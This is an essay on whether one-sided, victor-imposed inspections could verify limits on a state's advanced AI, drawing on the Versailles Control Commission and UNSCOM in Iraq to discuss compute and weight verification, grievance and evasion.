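# Could Victor-Imposed Verification Ever Apply to Advanced AI?

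## What victor-imposed verification is, and what it would inspect in AI

Victor-imposed verification is inspection that a defeated or coerced state must accept but that the states imposing it do not accept in return. After the First World War, for example, the Allied powers sent military officers into Germany to count its weapons and oversee their destruction. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors into Iraq to find and eliminate its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, along with its longer-range missiles.

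Whether anyone could do the same to a country's advanced AI is hypothetical, because no such regime exists for AI. The question still matters because governments increasingly treat the most capable AI models as a matter of national security, and the limits researchers have proposed for those models mostly take the form of agreements, which rivals may refuse to sign. A war, a severe crisis or a preventive campaign (strikes or sabotage meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have) might then leave one side able to dictate terms.

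### Checks by consent and checks by force

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. That definition does not fit a victor's inspections, because only one party is inspected and it accepted the rules under duress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines verification more loosely, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. This definition does not require consent, so it covers both negotiated and imposed verification. Below, "the inspected state" means the state under imposed controls, and "the inspecting coalition" means the states that impose and enforce them.

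Reciprocal verification, in which every party submits to the same checks, involves a lot of bargaining. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each government chose its figure according to how much doubt it could tolerate, not from a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Germany had no such bargaining power in 1919. Its delegates took no part in the peace conference, and the Allies declined to discuss the conditions they attached to the disarmament clauses. Allied inspectors then carried out 33,381 control missions, by Fred Tanner's count in *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992), a study of defeated states that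 he edited for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Daley also works through a reciprocal scheme for AI, in which the United States and China would declare large training projects in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. He acknowledges that it depends on both governments preferring mutual warning to secrecy, and that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to join. Victor-imposed verification would replace that shared interest with force, which is both its main attraction and the source of most of its problems.

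Coercive disarmament is the removal of a state's weapons under threat of force or sanctions, whereas the parties to arms control negotiate their limits. Charles Duelfer was deputy chairman of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998. In *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, he classifies those inspections as coercive because Iraq did not volunteer for them. He adds that Iraq was under a ceasefire resolution and had no peace treaty, so military action could resume, and sometimes did, if Iraq obstructed the inspectors.

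Disarmament does not always lead to verification. The Allies demilitarised Japan after 1945, but the later peace treaty set up no control regime, and the restraints came from Japan's own constitution. West Germany is harder to classify. From 1954 its new allies restricted what weapons it could produce, under a treaty that also made it a partner, and the controls ended only in 1986.

### The German and Iraqi regimes in outline

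Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, of June 1919, established the German regime. It required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men by the end of March 1920 and to abolish conscription and the general staff. Germany could have no air force, submarines, tanks or chemical weapons, and could manufacture its permitted arms only in factories that the Allies had approved. It also had to remove its fortifications west of a line fifty kilometres east of the Rhine.

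Three Inter-Allied commissions, for land, sea and air, supervised all this. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (the Control Commission) had the largest task, and its officers came from France, Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan. The United States sent none because its Senate had refused to ratify the treaty. Under Article 205 inspectors could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they wished, and under Article 207 Germany paid for them. Although the limits themselves had no end date, the Control Commission withdrew on 31 January 1927, according to the annotated treaty text in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. The naval commission had dissolved in 1924 and the air commission in 1922, though a smaller air committee stayed until 1926. After the withdrawal, the League of Nations kept a right to investigate, but according to Tanner its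 observers could make no on-site inspections and had left by 1930.

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting its terms. Iraq had to agree unconditionally to the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to give up any nuclear weapons work. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. UNSCOM oversaw chemical, biological and missile disarmament, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, oversaw the nuclear side. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end only when the Council agreed that disarmament was complete.

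An exchange of letters in May 1991 set out the inspectors' rights. According to the United Nations' history of UNSCOM, they could move without advance notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record and conduct interviews. These terms are usually shortened to "anytime, anywhere", and Iraq had negotiated none of them, according to a retrospective in The Conversation. UNSCOM mounted more than 250 missions before it withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. On 17 December 1999 the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion.

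Both texts presented one-sided disarmament as a beginning. The preamble to Part V tied Germany's obligations to a general limitation of armaments by all nations, and Resolution 687 described Iraq's obligations as steps towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. Neither text gave the inspected state a right to inspect anyone.

### What there is to inspect in an AI programme

Making a large AI model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of compute, which is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. In a training run, thousands of chips process the data, often for months, and produce a set of numbers called the model weights. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips. An inspector might look at any of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), whose title refers to the most common type of AI chip, sorts the measures in eight proposed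 international agreements. Seven of the agreements would put inspectors on site, five would monitor power consumption, and only two would monitor researchers' employment.

Most proposals start with the chips, because an outsider can count them and a supplier can withhold them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board credits one manufacturer, TSMC, with about 90 percent of the most advanced ones; three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector could therefore follow a chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 feasibility study, rates visits to chip factories, stores and data centres as possible today, but they take a lot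 of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Data centres, which house the chips, are easier to find because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images and they use a lot of electricity. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can also help to distinguish training from other computation. An inspector who metered the power supply would therefore learn something without seeing the model, though how much is still uncertain.

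A rule would most likely limit training runs, for example by capping the number of calculations that may go into one. Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared uses of compute were what the owner claimed and establishing that there were no undeclared uses. To check declared uses, inspectors could read logs, compare them with power measurements, or rerun part of the computation to see whether the result matches. Where inspectors cannot be sure, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require the owner to switch the chips off and someone to keep checking that they stay off.

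Model weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. This makes the use of finished models especially hard to supervise, since an inspector watching one data centre cannot see a copy running in another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights in a small number of monitored places, secured even against the developer's own staff. Algorithms and training data are also easy to copy. An inspector with access to the code could check whether it matches a declaration, but would also see the developer's most valuable secrets.

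Finally, an inspectorate could interview staff and use whistleblowers from the first day, because neither requires new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of these methods depends on how many people are in on a violation and how loyal they are. In a country that had just lost a war, loyalty might turn staff strongly against the inspectors.

Much of this has a precedent in the older regimes. The Allied naval commission could demand the designs of German warships, and UNSCOM could question scientists and copy their records. Model weights have no close equivalent, because anyone with a copy needs only chips to run the model, whereas someone with warship drawings would still need years to build the ship.

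No verification system of this kind is in place for AI, even by consent. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An AI accord announced in the United States that autumn relies on voluntary self-regulation by industry, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technical devices they describe have yet to be built or seriously tested.

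### Four questions for any scenario

Imposing controls requires someone who can accept them on the inspected state's behalf, as Iraq's government did in 1991, and a coalition powerful enough to force that acceptance. Tanner observes that few wars have led to formal arms controls on the loser. Often the fighting has already destroyed the weapons, or the winner occupies the whole country and needs no inspectors, or the war was too limited to give the winner enough power to impose controls. That leaves wars in which the loser is beaten but still has a state and much of its arsenal.

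Whether inspectors could verify limits on AI depends partly on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one. Integration is how deeply the technology is built into a country's civilian economy. Inspectors also need continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled items are, which they lose when access stops. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter their control regime through the owners' declarations. A state that signed under duress has less reason to declare honestly than one that wanted the agreement.

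The coalition's inspections could serve espionage because, as Daley warns, the access that reassures an inspector also exposes secrets. In a reciprocal regime, each government has to weigh the access it demands against the access it must grant, but a victor does not face this constraint. The Lowy Institute piece raises the concern that a verifier with leading AI laboratories of its own might use an inspection to study a rival's methods, and a coalition strong enough to dictate limits on AI would probably have such laboratories. The danger is intelligence capture, the use of an inspection body by one state's intelligence services for purposes outside the body's mandate. One partial safeguard is to employ inspectors directly. UNSCOM relied heavily on staff lent by governments, whereas UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002).

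It is also uncertain whether anyone could enforce the controls for long enough. The Control Commission's inspectors were in Germany for a little over seven years, and UNSCOM lasted less than eight in Iraq. How long an AI regime would need to last is unclear, but enforcement would probably get harder with time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall. If it does, each year a violation would take fewer chips and fit into a smaller, less conspicuous building.

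## Grievance: does imposing inspections create the resistance they meet?

Enforcement would also get harder over time if people in the inspected state came to hate the controls, and many writers on disarmament think that imposing controls makes this likely. They argue that people regard terms as illegitimate when foreign powers dictate them and do not observe them at home. Officials and citizens who see the terms that way protect whoever breaks them, so the inspected state complies only while someone forces it to. Tanner takes a version of this view in the UNIDIR study, writing that the coercive character of post-war controls prevents them from turning into lasting agreements. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, compared four cases of cheating for an American think tank and concluded that governments are more likely to violate agreements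 that others forced on them.

If imposing inspections creates the resistance they meet, giving inspectors more rights would do little for an AI verification regime. But a population can resent terms and still obey them, and a government can cheat for reasons that have little to do with resentment.

### Germany and the promise of general disarmament

Germany objected to one-sided terms before any inspectors arrived. The fourth of President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points called for guarantees "given and taken" that nations would reduce their armaments, which Tanner reads as a call for reciprocal disarmament. On 29 May 1919, in the covering letter to the *German Counter Proposals*, the German delegation complained that it had come to Versailles expecting the "Peace of Right" that the Allies had promised.

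The German delegation was nonetheless ready to accept much of the disarmament. According to notes in the State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, it agreed to abolish conscription if Germany entered the League of Nations at once as an equal and other states gave up conscription within two years. It would accept supervision only by the League. The Allies replied that Germany must disarm unconditionally and before they did, though they described this as one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction. Germany had asked for something close to reciprocal verification, but the Allies imposed verification on Germany alone, with a promise of reciprocity.

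Article 231, the war-guilt clause, made Germany accept responsibility for Allied losses in the war and so gave the Allies a basis for demanding reparations. It had nothing to do with weapons. Koch and colleagues recount that the German government resigned after failing to get the clause removed, and that its successor signed the treaty because refusal would have invited invasion and perhaps revolution. Most Germans had also lived far from the fighting, and many doubted that their army had lost and blamed the politicians who had signed. The inspectors therefore arrived among people who were already angry about guilt, reparations and defeat, so it is hard to say how much the one-sidedness of the inspections added to that anger.

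Inspectors met hostility. Tanner quotes a slogan of the time, "Wehrlos, ehrlos" (without defence, without honour), and describes how Germans blamed the Control Commission for unemployment because it was closing arms factories just as hundreds of thousands of demobilised soldiers were looking for work. In autumn 1924, crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned inspectors' vehicles. Koch and colleagues note that historians disagree about whether such harassment seriously hampered the inspectors' work.

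Officials were probably the greater obstacle. The Allies had asked Germany to set up a liaison committee to coordinate the inspections, and the army put in charge of it a Prussian general who strongly opposed the treaty. Its officers often delayed access on safety grounds, and factories nearly always had warning of visits that were meant to be a surprise. In Bavaria the state government openly opposed disarming paramilitary groups. The Control Commission eventually stopped trying to dissolve such groups and settled for taking their weapons.

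Yet plenty of Germans did not shield violators. The Control Commission paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of any hidden arms they revealed, capped at 10,000 marks, with money the German government had to advance. Tanner reports the Commission's claim that it received 20 million denunciations. That number is hard to believe for a country of some sixty million people, but even a small fraction of it would mean informing was common.

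Some politicians disclosed violations without being paid. In late 1926 Social Democrats leaked to the *Manchester Guardian* that the army had produced aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the evasions at length in parliament. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors a few weeks later. In November 1931 the German supreme court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, to eighteen months in prison over an article about the army's secret aviation work. Most states punish people who publish military secrets, but this secret was a breach of a treaty that Germany had ratified. Ossietzky's case supports the claim that officials shielded violators, but the leaks and denunciations count against extending that claim to citizens in general.

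Compliance did follow coercion for a while, but threatening occupation worked better than carrying it out. Germany disarmed faster after the Allies threatened to occupy more territory in 1920, and again after an ultimatum in 1921. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations in January 1923, Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors, which stopped nearly all inspections for most of the year.

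Conciliation did not work well either. Germany signed the Locarno treaties in 1925, accepting its western borders, and joined the League in 1926. Koch and colleagues find that the new goodwill had little effect on Germany's compliance with the disarmament terms. If resentment had been the main cause of the violations, they should have become rarer as Germany's treatment improved.

A defender of the grievance argument can reply that the largest complaint remained unresolved, because the general disarmament that the Allies had held out as a prospect in 1919 had not happened. Tanner himself blames the collapse of the Versailles system less on the imposition of terms than on the League's failure to disarm everyone else. *From Versailles to Geneva* (2006), a journal article on interwar disarmament, does list unilateral cuts that the victors made to their own arms and military budgets, as well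 as the naval limits that the main sea powers agreed among themselves. The victors never accepted inspection of the kind they had imposed on Germany, though.

The League's disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. That December the main powers conceded Germany "equality of rights" in principle, within a system that would provide security for all nations. An American telegram published by the State Department (1933) describes this concession as the apparent cornerstone of Germany's later demands. By October 1933 the two sides were close on inspection as well. The press report *Germany's Withdrawal* quotes a speaker, apparently the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, as saying that Germany had "quite rightly" insisted that supervision apply to every country, not just one or two. But France wanted a trial period first, to test German good faith, and Germany refused.

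Germany, with Adolf Hitler now chancellor, left the conference on 14 October 1933. Its foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, blamed the highly armed states for failing to meet their obligations to disarm, according to the newspaper report *Still Room for Hope*. The other delegates rejected this explanation, saying they had provided for equality, according to *Snub to Germany*. An American diplomatic report in the State Department's records suggests that domestic politics partly motivated the exit, and Hitler put his policy to a plebiscite the next month. He was already expanding secret rearmament, so the broken promise to disarm was probably a pretext for him, though a useful one because many Germans believed in the grievance. In April 1935 the League's Council condemned him for restoring conscription, and his government dismissed the resolution as "a new discrimination against Germany".

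### Iraq, sanctions and Iran

The embargo on Iraqi exports let the Security Council put pressure on Iraq without using troops, but ordinary Iraqis suffered most of the harm while their government decided whether to comply. The government made this worse in 1991 by rejecting a UN offer to let it sell a limited amount of oil to pay for food and medicine. It accepted a similar scheme only in 1996.

The death toll is disputed. In 1999 UNICEF estimated that half a million more young children had died between 1991 and 1998 than would have if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Surveys after 2003 found no such jump in child deaths, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had rigged the survey behind the estimate. If they are right, the government manufactured part of the grievance, although the hardship was real.

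This grievance did most of its damage outside Iraq. Hatt (2001), who spent about three years as an UNSCOM commissioner from the British defence ministry, describes in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* how neighbouring countries sympathised with Iraq, partly because nobody was forcing Israel to disarm, and how Western concern grew about the effects of sanctions. Iraq exploited both with increasing success, which made it harder for the Security Council to stay united. It is almost impossible to judge whether resentment also led Iraqis to shield violators, because in a dictatorship fear would have kept most of them silent anyway.

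Hatt agrees that Iraq received special treatment and felt aggrieved by it. He also thinks Iraq intended from the beginning to keep as much of its weapons capability as it could, expecting the world to lose interest eventually. Hatt worked for one of the states that imposed the inspections, so his reading of Iraqi motives is not neutral, but the timing supports him. Iraq had little experience of inspections or post-war sanctions when it began to deceive the inspectors, so at most it resented the terms themselves.

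Iraq destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 war, without inspectors present, and then failed for more than a decade to give a convincing account of what it had done. Saddam Hussein thus prolonged the sanctions, and eventually brought on an invasion, over weapons he no longer had.

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported on Saddam's motives. Its leader was Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy chairman. According to Koch and colleagues, the group concluded that Saddam planned to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, mainly to restore Iraq's power relative to Iran. Until then he had a reason to keep Iran uncertain about what weapons Iraq still had, since the two countries had fought for eight years and Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops. Koch and colleagues add that analysts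 have offered several explanations and that the true one may never be known.

If Iran was the main reason, fairer treatment by the United States and Britain would not have removed it, because opening American laboratories to Iraqi inspectors would not have made Iran less threatening. One-sidedness still mattered because it left Iraq weaker than a neighbour, not because it was insulting. Germany similarly feared Poland in the early 1920s, though Koch and colleagues cite one historian who thought the army encouraged the fear for its own purposes. This kind of insecurity is easy to confuse with wounded pride, but more respectful inspectors, who might be acceptable to a humiliated state, would not protect an exposed state from its neighbour.

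### Would they have cheated anyway?

The German army might well have rearmed under any terms. Its commander from 1920 to 1926, Hans von Seeckt, began planning evasion almost as soon as the treaty took effect, in order to make Germany a great military power again. A negotiated limit would have stood in the way of that aim just as the imposed one did.

Some states have cheated on agreements they consented to. Koch and colleagues include the Soviet Union, whose large radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Moscow had negotiated as an equal. They also include North Korea, which took economic benefits in return for nuclear restraint and violated the deal. The Soviet case ended better than the others, since Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar without anyone threatening force. But that took six years of American pressure and a new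 Soviet leader, and it is only one case. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose examples in which somebody had cheated, so their comparison cannot establish whether imposed agreements fail more often than negotiated ones.

The period after 1945 is even harder to reconcile with the grievance argument. The victors occupied Germany and Japan, abolished their armed forces and met far less resistance than the Control Commission had. Koch and colleagues attribute this to the completeness of the defeat, which led both leaders and the public to accept disarmament. If they are right, resentment depends less on how harsh the terms are than on whether people believe they lost.

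Resentment also does not always lead to secret violations. The UNIDIR study also covers the 1947 peace treaties, which limited the forces of Italy, Finland and other countries. The Italian government felt betrayed and threatened to reject its treaty, but the Cold War turned its former enemies into allies, and they soon let it rearm openly. Finland remained under its restrictions until 1990 and acquired some prohibited aircraft and missiles by reinterpreting the text. Both countries had a lawful way to loosen their terms, which Germany did not find until much later.

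The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the grievance argument, in which imposition adds to resistance when the losers do not accept that they lost, feel vulnerable to an armed neighbour and see no lawful way out of the terms. Where these conditions are missing, even severe terms can last.

### What imposed limits on AI might provoke

How this applies to AI is a matter of inference, but resentment of the controls would probably depend on how many people they affected. A cap on the largest training runs might go almost unnoticed, because hospitals, schools and most firms use models trained by others. Stricter controls could disrupt everyday services, which can run in the same data centres as training. If inspectors closed a data centre because they could not tell what it was doing, a hospital might lose the software that reads its scans and a school its tutoring programme.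 The Control Commission became unpopular partly by closing arms factories. Closing data centres could affect many more people, most of whom would have had no part in the forbidden work.

The coalition could soften this by offering access to its own models, much as Hatt recommends combining rewards with threats. But this could easily create a new grievance, because the inspected state would depend on foreign companies for services its own firms were no longer allowed to develop, and those companies would profit from the ban.

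The coalition would also have to explain why it was still developing what it had forbidden. It could argue that very capable models are dangerous in anyone's hands, but that would be hard to believe while its own laboratories kept building them. Or it could argue that the inspected government cannot be trusted, which is close to a war-guilt clause. The Allies at least reduced their own forces in the 1920s, but a coalition of leading AI powers would probably keep improving its models, leaving the inspected state further behind each year. A promise to accept the same limits later might help if, unlike the promise in the Versailles treaty, it came with a date and a means of checking it.

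Whether citizens would shield violators is harder to guess. Many Germans could come across a hidden store of rifles, but a secret training run might involve only a small team whose careers the controls would have threatened. Paying informers might therefore work less well than it did in the 1920s. But some AI researchers consider the most advanced systems dangerous to everyone, including their own country, and might report violations out of conviction, as some Social Democrats did because they feared their own army. The coalition could encourage them by offering asylum and jobs abroad.

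Iraq's use of ambiguity about its weapons may be the most worrying precedent. Chemical weapons leave residues and empty shells that inspectors can examine, but a government that had deleted a model's weights could hardly prove that no copy survived. If it also feared a neighbour with advanced AI, it might prefer to keep others unsure, and the coalition could wrongly conclude from its silence that it had kept a copy. Guaranteeing its protection against that neighbour might then improve compliance more than additional inspections would.

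## Evasion: what inspectors in Germany and Iraq found and missed

Inspectors who disarm a defeated state have to establish what weapons existed, destroy them, and then watch for their return. The Control Commission and UNSCOM both destroyed many weapons, but they were much less successful at establishing what had existed. This hampered the rest of their work, because inspectors who do not know how many weapons there were at the start cannot tell how many are left. That uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which by then had almost no forbidden weapons left.

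### Germany: millions of rifles and no starting figure

Allied inspectors made trial visits to Germany from September 1919, before the treaty was in force, at the German government's request. The government hoped that an early start would keep inspections within the three months that the draft treaty allowed. According to Tanner's chapter in the UNIDIR study, about 400 Allied officers carried out the inspections, supported by another thousand staff. They completed 33,381 control missions in thirty-nine and a half months of active work, or roughly 28 a day.

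By the spring of 1922 the German government had destroyed 5,855,000 rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million shells and mines and 13,383 aircraft under the supervision of Allied officers.

Nobody could say what share of the German arsenal these figures represented. The army had demobilised and its units had scrapped or passed on many of their weapons before the inspectors could count anything. Germany and the Control Commission then argued for years about how many weapons had gone in those first months. The treaty also left "war material" undefined, so an officer who found a store of sporting rifles had to decide for himself whether they counted. Tanner concludes that the Allies never had accurate figures for what Germany held.

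After the Ruhr crisis, the Allies tried to settle whether Germany had complied with its disarmament terms by carrying out a general inspection, which took five months and more than 2,000 visits. They found that Germany had complied in 95 percent of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how much each case mattered. The Allies' remaining complaints were that the general staff still existed, the army was training irregular forces, the police were too heavily armed and arms factories had not fully converted to civilian work. Germany admitted some of this but argued that it was too minor to justify more foreign supervision. The Allies disagreed and kept their troops in the Rhineland past the scheduled withdrawal date.

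The inspectors could find hardware. At one plant in Saxony they discovered six hundred hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns. They were much worse at finding disguised organisations. The army had moved its general staff into a new department with a dull name, the Truppenamt (Troop Office). Seeckt meanwhile treated the permitted 100,000 men as a *Führerheer*, an army of leaders who could command a far larger force once Germany was free to raise one. Counting the soldiers did not reveal this plan.

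The most serious violations took place where inspectors had no right to go. The German army took its forbidden work to the Soviet Union, which wanted German know-how. The two armies arranged tank and artillery work at Kazan, poison gas experiments at Saratov and pilot training at the Lipetsk airbase. After Germany and Soviet Russia restored relations at Rapallo in 1922, private firms joined in. Junkers built aircraft in the Soviet Union, Krupp began illegally producing shells and grenades, and the shipbuilder Blohm und Voss worked on submarines. German submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The Commission had stationed eight officers permanently in Essen, the centre of the arms industry, but they could not follow a company's engineers abroad. Even German ministers did not know the full extent of the work in the Soviet Union, because the army did not tell them.

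Some of the evasion was close to legal. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander who drafted the first disarmament scheme, wanted to control Germany's military budget as well as its weapons, but the treaty did not limit spending. Germany put the money into research and design. One result was the "pocket battleship", a fast, heavily armed ship that nominally met the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

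How much this contributed to German strength in the late 1930s is debatable. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the cadre army, because Germany had no heavy weapons and could not have matched even France's active forces if it had mobilised every illegally trained man. He takes the forbidden development and testing more seriously, because it kept German industry from falling behind. On his account, the Control Commission removed most of the weapons Germany had in 1919 but did little about its ability to design better ones. The remedy would have been to watch for the weapons' return, but nobody inspected German sites after 1927, and Germany was rearming more or less openly from 1932.

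### Iraq: accounting for 819 missiles

UNSCOM began with a false inventory. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles in 1991 and secretly kept another 85. It also concealed all of its biological weapons. By the end of 1991 the inspectors had destroyed the missile equipment Iraq had declared and had concluded that there must be more. In March 1992 Iraq admitted this but said it had secretly destroyed the rest the previous summer.

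The inspectors therefore had to reconstruct the arsenal, using a method they called material balance. They added up what Iraq had made or imported, subtracted what it had fired, lost or destroyed, and treated any remainder as possibly hidden. The method works best when an outsider knows the starting figure. For missiles, that outsider was the Soviet Union, which had supplied nearly all of them, and UNSCOM obtained its delivery data, including the serial numbers of engines. The table follows UNSCOM's last full account of its work, circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

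| What happened to the imported missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents, some with independent support |
| Used in tests and modification, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents, some with independent support |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all with independent support |
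| Destroyed in front of inspectors, July 1991 | 48 | The inspectors' own observation |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and engine remains from 83 |
| Total | 819 | |

In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that they had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported. They had physically confirmed only 131, by watching the destruction or later digging up the engines. For the rest, they relied on Iraqi paperwork and whatever outsiders could confirm. They never accounted for several related items, including seven missiles that Iraq had built itself, about fifty warheads and more than 500 tonnes of a propellant that only the banned missiles used.

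Destroying chemical weapons was dangerous but more straightforward. About 100 experts from 23 countries spent two years eliminating the declared stockpile and finished in June 1994, according to *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. Over the whole of UNSCOM's life, 40,048 chemical munitions, somewhat more than half of them filled, and 411 tonnes of bulk agent, mostly mustard, were destroyed, according to tables in the Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Hatt says the inspectors destroyed more than the 1991 bombing campaign did. That is true at least for chemical munitions, since the same tables list about 34,000 as lost in the war.

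The nuclear inspectors had a worse starting point, because the IAEA's routine checks before the war had missed the entire weapons programme. Iraq had planned to have its first bomb in 1991. Saddam at first tried to conceal the whole effort, but aggressive inspections forced him to admit it. By October 1997 the IAEA could report that it had custody of all known stocks of imported uranium compounds, that inspectors had dealt with all known equipment usable only for enrichment, and that Iraq's research reactor fuel had left the country. The main buildings of the weapons development plant at Al Atheer were also gone.

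### Al-Hakam and the defection of Hussein Kamel

For more than four years Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme. Its main production plant, al-Hakam, stood in the desert about 60 kilometres from Baghdad, according to the United Nations (2005). Iraq presented it as a civilian factory. Several people told the Iraq Survey Group that the plant made a biological pesticide in the 1990s to justify its equipment. The story was easy to maintain because a fermentor that grows bacteria for killing insects can also grow anthrax, which made civilian and weapons use very hard to distinguish. Between 1992 and 1994, with inspectors in the country, Iraq installed new fermentors at al-Hakam, expanded its power and water supplies and put up buildings for much larger equipment.

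The inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme through its purchases. Iraq had acquired about 32 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients on which bacteria multiply, and could not show that the missing part had been used for a legitimate purpose. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council it could only conclude that there was a high risk Iraq had used the media to make biological agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing them, though it still denied having put any into weapons.

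A month later Iraq threatened to end all cooperation unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan. Kamel was Saddam's son-in-law and had run the weapons programmes for much of the previous decade. Iraq dropped its deadline within a week and invited back Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM. Iraqi ministers told him that Kamel had hidden information without their knowledge. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq now admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and on 20 August UNSCOM took possession of a large cache of documents.

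Kamel deserves only part of the credit for these admissions. Iraq made the July admission before he left, and the main ones before Ekéus interviewed him on 22 August. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the inspectors' record of that interview, contains relatively little about biological weapons that Iraq had not already conceded. The Iraqi government seems to have made the later admissions because it did not know what Kamel would reveal.

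The disclosures embarrassed UNSCOM as well. In June 1995 Ekéus had reported that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was done. The new papers showed, among other things, that Iraq's programme for the nerve agent VX was much larger than it had admitted. The 1999 United Nations report concedes that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors during their first four years, and that they had to revise favourable findings based mostly on taking Iraqi declarations at face value. Iraq destroyed Al-Hakam in 1996 under UN supervision.

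UNSCOM was also supposed to watch for rearmament indefinitely, with regular checks on factories that had both civilian and military uses. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group judged that this monitoring had made it complicated and risky to misuse civilian plants for biological weapons up to the end of 1998, though Hatt often thought it futile. After the inspectors left, Iraq sped up its missile work and authorised designs with ranges well beyond the 150-kilometre limit. In February 2003, with UNMOVIC's inspectors in the country, a panel of experts reviewed Iraq's new Al Samud II missile. The UN banned it, and its destruction began in March.

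### Weapons that no longer existed

Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 harmed it more than the weapons could have helped it. Iraq may have expected the destruction to end the problem, but it left Iraq claiming, without proof, that each item was gone.

The inspectors had good reason to doubt such claims. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles. Analysts worked out in 1995 that the true figure was 83. Iraq had inflated the number to hide that it was making its own engines. It also changed its account of its mobile launchers. It first blamed the loss of several on the war with Iran, then said it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991, and in 1997 moved the date to October. Each correction came after inspectors had challenged the previous version.

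In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either demonstrate that it still had banned items or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled the most important information and so had to supply the proof. This was a sensible rule for dealing with a habitual liar, but it gave Iraq no way to satisfy the inspectors if the proof did not exist. A government that had hidden its weapons would have looked much the same to an inspector as one that had destroyed them without keeping adequate records, and both would have insisted that they had nothing.

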